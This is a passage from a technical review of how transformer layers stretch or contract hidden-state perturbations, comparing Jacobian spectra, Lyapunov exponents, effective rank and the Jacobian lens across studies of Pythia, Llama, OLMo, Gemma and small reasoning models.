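| Corrected exponent, average over layers, trained | 2.32 | 2.17 |
| Whole stack, uncorrected, untrained | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Whole stack, uncorrected, trained | about 1.1 | 0.58 |

Before training, the exponents fell with depth in both models, possibly because normalization makes each update less sensitive to perturbations as the norm grows. Training then made every layer more expansive, although the last layer of Pythia-70M first dropped to 0.22 at step 128. After training, the average layer stretched its most sensitive direction about tenfold relative to the norm.

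The whole stack changed much less, because successive layers stretch different directions. Farid measures this with a coherence κ, the logarithm of the stack's largest singular value divided by the sum of the logarithms of each layer's largest singular value. It is 1 if each layer maps its most stretched direction onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Training roughly halved κ in both models, from 0.67 to 0.36 in the smaller one and from 0.52 to 0.22 in the larger one.

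Farid does not correct the whole-stack exponent for norm growth, but the published averages allow a rough correction. For the trained Pythia-160M, dividing the whole-stack exponent of 0.58 by κ gives an uncorrected average of about 2.6 per layer. The corrected average is 2.17, so norm growth accounts for nearly 0.5 per layer. Subtracting this from 0.58 leaves a corrected whole-stack exponent of about 0.1. Allowing for rounding, the most stretched perturbation grows at most about tenfold relative to the norm over the whole network. The same calculation for Pythia-70M gives a similar limit. Perturbations in most other directions could therefore shrink relative to the norm.

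Farid lists the number of expanding directions as an open problem. The top singular value doesn't determine this number, since each context has thousands of possible directions. The exponent is also measured over all 16 positions together. If attention copied a perturbation from the first token to all 16, its total length would grow fourfold, adding 1.39 to the exponent, without growing at any one position. The correction uses the norm of the whole array, which a single token with a very long vector could dominate. It is unclear whether the pattern holds in larger models or longer contexts.

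### Spectra across depth

After their grid experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts computed the complete Jacobian of every layer in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They recorded the last token's hidden state in 1,000 passages from WikiText-2 and passed each state alone through a copy of the layer. The attention weight of a single token on itself is always 1, so these Jacobians leave out any change in the information that attention brings in from the context.

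For Llama, the results fall into three ranges:

| Layers | Largest singular value divided by smallest | Self-alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | about 1,000,000 | 0.07 |
| 5–19 | 100 to 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 20–31 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 0.56 |

Self-alignment compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the output directions it maps them to. It is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace and about 0.016 if they are unrelated.

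In the middle layers, only 17% to 30% of the eigenvalues had a magnitude above 1, so most of the corresponding modes contracted. In the late layers, the eigenvalues spread out again. By this measure, contraction is most widespread in the middle of the network. The exact share of expanding eigenvalues is uncertain, because an appendix gives it as 33% to 61%. Across the middle and late layers, the largest singular value stays fairly stable, but the smallest falls almost to zero toward the end, so the late layers still strongly shrink some directions.

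Eigenvalues can also be misleading about a single pass through a layer. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (0.5x + 10y, 0.5y) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, so every perturbation eventually shrinks if the map repeats. But a perturbation of (0, 1) becomes ten times as long in the first step and stays longer than it started for seven steps. Matrices like this are called non-normal, and Fernando and Guitchounts found strong non-normality in the early layers.

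The reported eigenvalues are those of the Jacobian averaged over all passages, so some of the reported contraction could come from rotations that cancel in the average. If the Jacobian rotates a perturbation by 60 degrees for half the passages and by −60 degrees for the other half, the average Jacobian halves the perturbation's length, although none of the individual Jacobians shrinks it.

About 98% of the eigenvalues form complex pairs, which combine rotation with stretching or shrinking. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that trained transformers process information through rotations. However, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% are complex too.

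Llama's late layers come closer than its early ones to passing perturbations through unchanged. The size of R relative to J, measured by the root of the sum of squared entries, falls from 0.963 to 0.518 over the network. If R's response were perpendicular to the perturbation on average, a ratio of 0.518 would make a random perturbation about 17% longer. Fernando and Guitchounts do not correct for norm growth, so this expansion in absolute distance could still be contraction in relative distance.

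In an untrained OLMo, the eigenvalues clustered near 1 after the first layer, and self-alignment was 0.95 in the middle layers and 0.98 in the late ones. Training lowered self-alignment to 0.65 and 0.86, respectively, and spread the eigenvalues out. The late layers' resemblance to the identity therefore comes mostly from the architecture, not from learned attractors.

### Fewer effective directions

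Multiplying the layers' Jacobians shows how many independent perturbations matter at the output. Fernando and Guitchounts measure this number by the effective rank, which is k if k singular values are equal and the others are zero. The effective rank was about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, 6.7 for all 32 of its layers, and 5.9 for all of Gemma. According to their summary, Golden (2025) used a different method and found a similarly small number of dominant directions in Llama 3.2 3B.

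Effective rank does not depend on overall scale, so a low value does not imply contraction. Singular values of 200 and 10 stretch both directions, yet they give the same effective rank as 2 and 0.1, about 1.02. In these models, the rank falls most steeply when the product includes the early layers. Large eigenvalues there amplify a few directions, which is a different process from late layers pulling states together.

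Training lowers the effective rank. For all layers of OLMo, it fell from about 326 before training to 42 after. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the drop as two orders of magnitude, but comparing all layers before and after training gives a drop of less than eightfold. Their larger figure matches a comparison with the untrained model's last layer alone, which has an effective rank of about 4,006. They also kept only 512 singular values when they multiplied the layers, which may have lowered the untrained figure of 326.

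Removing the non-normal part of every Jacobian while keeping the eigenvalues raised Llama's effective rank from 7 to 45. Replacing that part with random numbers of the same total size raised it to 216, so the low rank depends on structure the weights learned in training.

The group also sorted the coordinates of the hidden state into communities whose values vary together across passages. In trained OLMo, 24 of 32 layers stretched perturbations more in coordinates that connect several communities; before training, none did. In Gemma, 13 of 42 layers stretched perturbations less in those coordinates. The communities help predict which coordinates a layer amplifies, but not whether neighbouring states approach each other.

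### Coupling between blocks

Farid's falling κ suggests that training makes successive layers less coordinated. Fernando and Guitchounts measured the overlap between the 64 directions one layer writes to most strongly and the 64 the next layer responds to most strongly. In Llama, the overlap was 0.016, exactly the level expected by chance, but in OLMo it rose from 0.016 to 0.032 during training.

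Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *Transformer block coupling and its correlation with generalization in LLMs*. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, the study covered more than 30 models and found that the singular vectors of different blocks align. Stronger alignment correlated with better benchmark scores (R² = 0.80).

Aubry and colleagues measured only R, without the skip connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts did the same, the overlap barely changed in Llama, but in trained OLMo it rose to an average of 0.060, and to between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. So the skip connection explains part of the difference in OLMo but little in Llama. Using isolated tokens may also matter.

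Neither kind of alignment shows whether states contract. The layer lengthens every perturbation by 50% if R is 0.5 times the identity, and shortens it by 50% if R is −0.5 times the identity. R has the same singular values in both cases and can have the same singular directions.

### Attention, MLPs and normalization

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured each component of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, separately to find out which ones stretch perturbations. They found the same pattern in this model and in Phi-4-mini.

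The MLPs could stretch some perturbations at every layer. The factor by which they multiplied squared length, averaged over all directions, was above 1 in all but the first few layers and increased toward the end of the network. Attention also had a top singular value above 1 at every layer. A perturbation changes both the vectors that attention mixes and the weights used to mix them. Only the change in weights is nonlinear, and Jaca and colleagues attribute attention's state-dependent amplification to it.

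However, their measure of attention covers all positions together and grows roughly with the square root of the number of positions. As in Farid's measurement, some of the amplification may therefore come from copying a perturbation across positions, which can happen even if the mixing weights do not change.

Normalization works in the opposite direction. Without its learned weights, its Jacobian is

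(√D / ‖h‖) P

where D is the number of coordinates and P removes the part of a perturbation that points along h. A longer h therefore weakens the perturbation that reaches the next component, while the skip connection carries the full perturbation forward.

This matters for the rising sensitivity of late MLPs because Jaca and colleagues measured it at the MLPs' normalized input. If normalization divides a perturbation by 10 and the MLP then triples it, the MLP adds only 0.3 times the original perturbation to the residual stream.

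Jaca and colleagues then perturbed a single token slightly and followed the effect through the complete layers. The perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed roughly constant through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, its size was almost exactly proportional to its starting size (fitted exponent 0.993), so the product of Jacobians should describe the perturbation well there.

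This is direct evidence of late contraction in absolute distance, and norm growth can't explain it. But it covers only perturbations that earlier layers have already amplified and rotated. Late layers could remove information about the input that is no longer needed for the next prediction, while still stretching a random displacement introduced in the same layer. Jaca and colleagues suggest that the model's prediction is becoming sharper, which would also fit an explanation based on the output layer.

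Jaca and colleagues compare their result with the spectra from Fernando and Guitchounts, but they found a plateau in the middle layers and shrinkage at the end, whereas Fernando and Guitchounts's average Jacobians contract most widely in the middle. The late Jacobians become more symmetric, but this does not imply contraction, because the identity matrix is symmetric and shrinks nothing.

### The Jacobian lens

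The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses average Jacobians to decode hidden states. Each Jacobian describes how a small change to the hidden state at one position in an intermediate layer affects the final states at later positions. The lens averages these Jacobians over texts and over the gap between positions, multiplies a hidden state by the average, and then applies the final normalization and the unembedding.

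Ostrow and colleagues explain what this average selects in terms of Lyapunov exponents. For a unit direction v, the length of the lens's output is

a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average length of the response in individual cases. The coherence ρ_τ is near 1 if the response points the same way at different later positions, and ρ_c is near 1 if it points the same way in different texts. The lens therefore favours perturbations that grow through the layers and have consistent effects.

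A small value need not indicate contraction. With a = 3, ρ_τ = 0.5 and ρ_c = 0.2, the output has length 0.3, even though the perturbation triples in length on average across individual cases. Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of average and individual Jacobians could differ greatly in four open models. Their theory also predicted which directions the lens would rank highest in a small transformer trained on an artificial task.

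The lens provides little evidence about late contraction at a single position because it measures only effects on later positions. Ostrow and colleagues note, however, that the Jacobian approaches the identity near the output, so growth over depth has less influence on which directions the lens selects there.

### What the measurements show about late layers

| | Quantity | Positions | Corrected for norm growth | Late layers |
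|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | Largest singular value | All 16 together | Per layer, but not for the whole stack | At least one direction expands |
| Fernando and Guitchounts | Eigenvalues and singular values | One token without context | No | Closer to the identity, with some directions almost erased |
| Jaca and colleagues | Singular values of components, and the size of a small perturbation | One token for MLPs, all for attention | No | MLPs become more sensitive, but the perturbation shrinks |
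| Ostrow and colleagues | Average Jacobian to the final layer | Effect on later positions | No | Closer to the identity |

These results can all be true, because a late layer may pass most perturbations on with little change, greatly stretch a few, and remove others that earlier layers have amplified. But the results do not agree on a general pull toward the undisturbed trajectory. Basu's measurements in GPT-2 Small also differ from those of Jaca and colleagues, since the absolute error there grew in the last two layers.

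### Nearby and distant trajectories

Even if every small perturbation around a trajectory shrank, distant trajectories would not have to meet. Consider the rule

x → x + 0.25(x − x³)

One example is a one-dimensional map with attractors at −1 and 1. Two sequences that start at 0.9 and 1.1 are half as far apart after one step, and the same happens near −1. But sequences that start at −0.1 and 0.1 move apart and end at −1 and 1. So we can't tell from contraction around each end point whether the two end points are the same.

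For a map F with Jacobian J, the difference between the outputs for two states a and b is

F(b) − F(a) = ∫₀¹ J(a + s(b − a)) (b − a) ds

The integral adds up the Jacobian's effect at every point on the straight line from a to b. If the Jacobian shrinks perturbations at all those points, the two outputs are closer together than a and b. Measurements at a and b alone don't cover the states in between, which for distant prompts may be states that no text produces. The sharp jumps in interpolation experiments suggest that the Jacobian can be large at these intermediate states.

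Storm and colleagues (2023), whose work Farid summarizes, found this kind of structure in simpler networks trained to classify inputs. Ridges of large Lyapunov exponents separated the regions of different classes. Boundaries between basins can also be much more complicated than a single ridge. In Farid's simulation of an oscillator with two wells, the boundary between the basins was smooth under weak forcing but fractal under stronger forcing. Near a fractal boundary, tiny differences in the starting point can determine which well the oscillator ends up in.

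Shrinkage can also be temporary. Jaca and colleagues let a model generate text from a prompt and from a slightly perturbed version of it. The hidden states of the two runs often moved closer together while the runs produced the same tokens, then separated quickly once a token differed. About 90% of pairs stayed close and then separated in a jump. This happened over generated tokens, not layers, but it shows that two trajectories can separate after a stretch with a negative exponent.

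A positive top exponent also does not rule out that prompts with the same next token approach a common region, because the differences between their states may lie mainly in directions that shrink. Researchers could test this by applying each layer's Jacobian to the differences between neighbouring states with the same next token, then doing the same for differences of equal length between states with different next tokens and comparing the results. None of these groups made that comparison.
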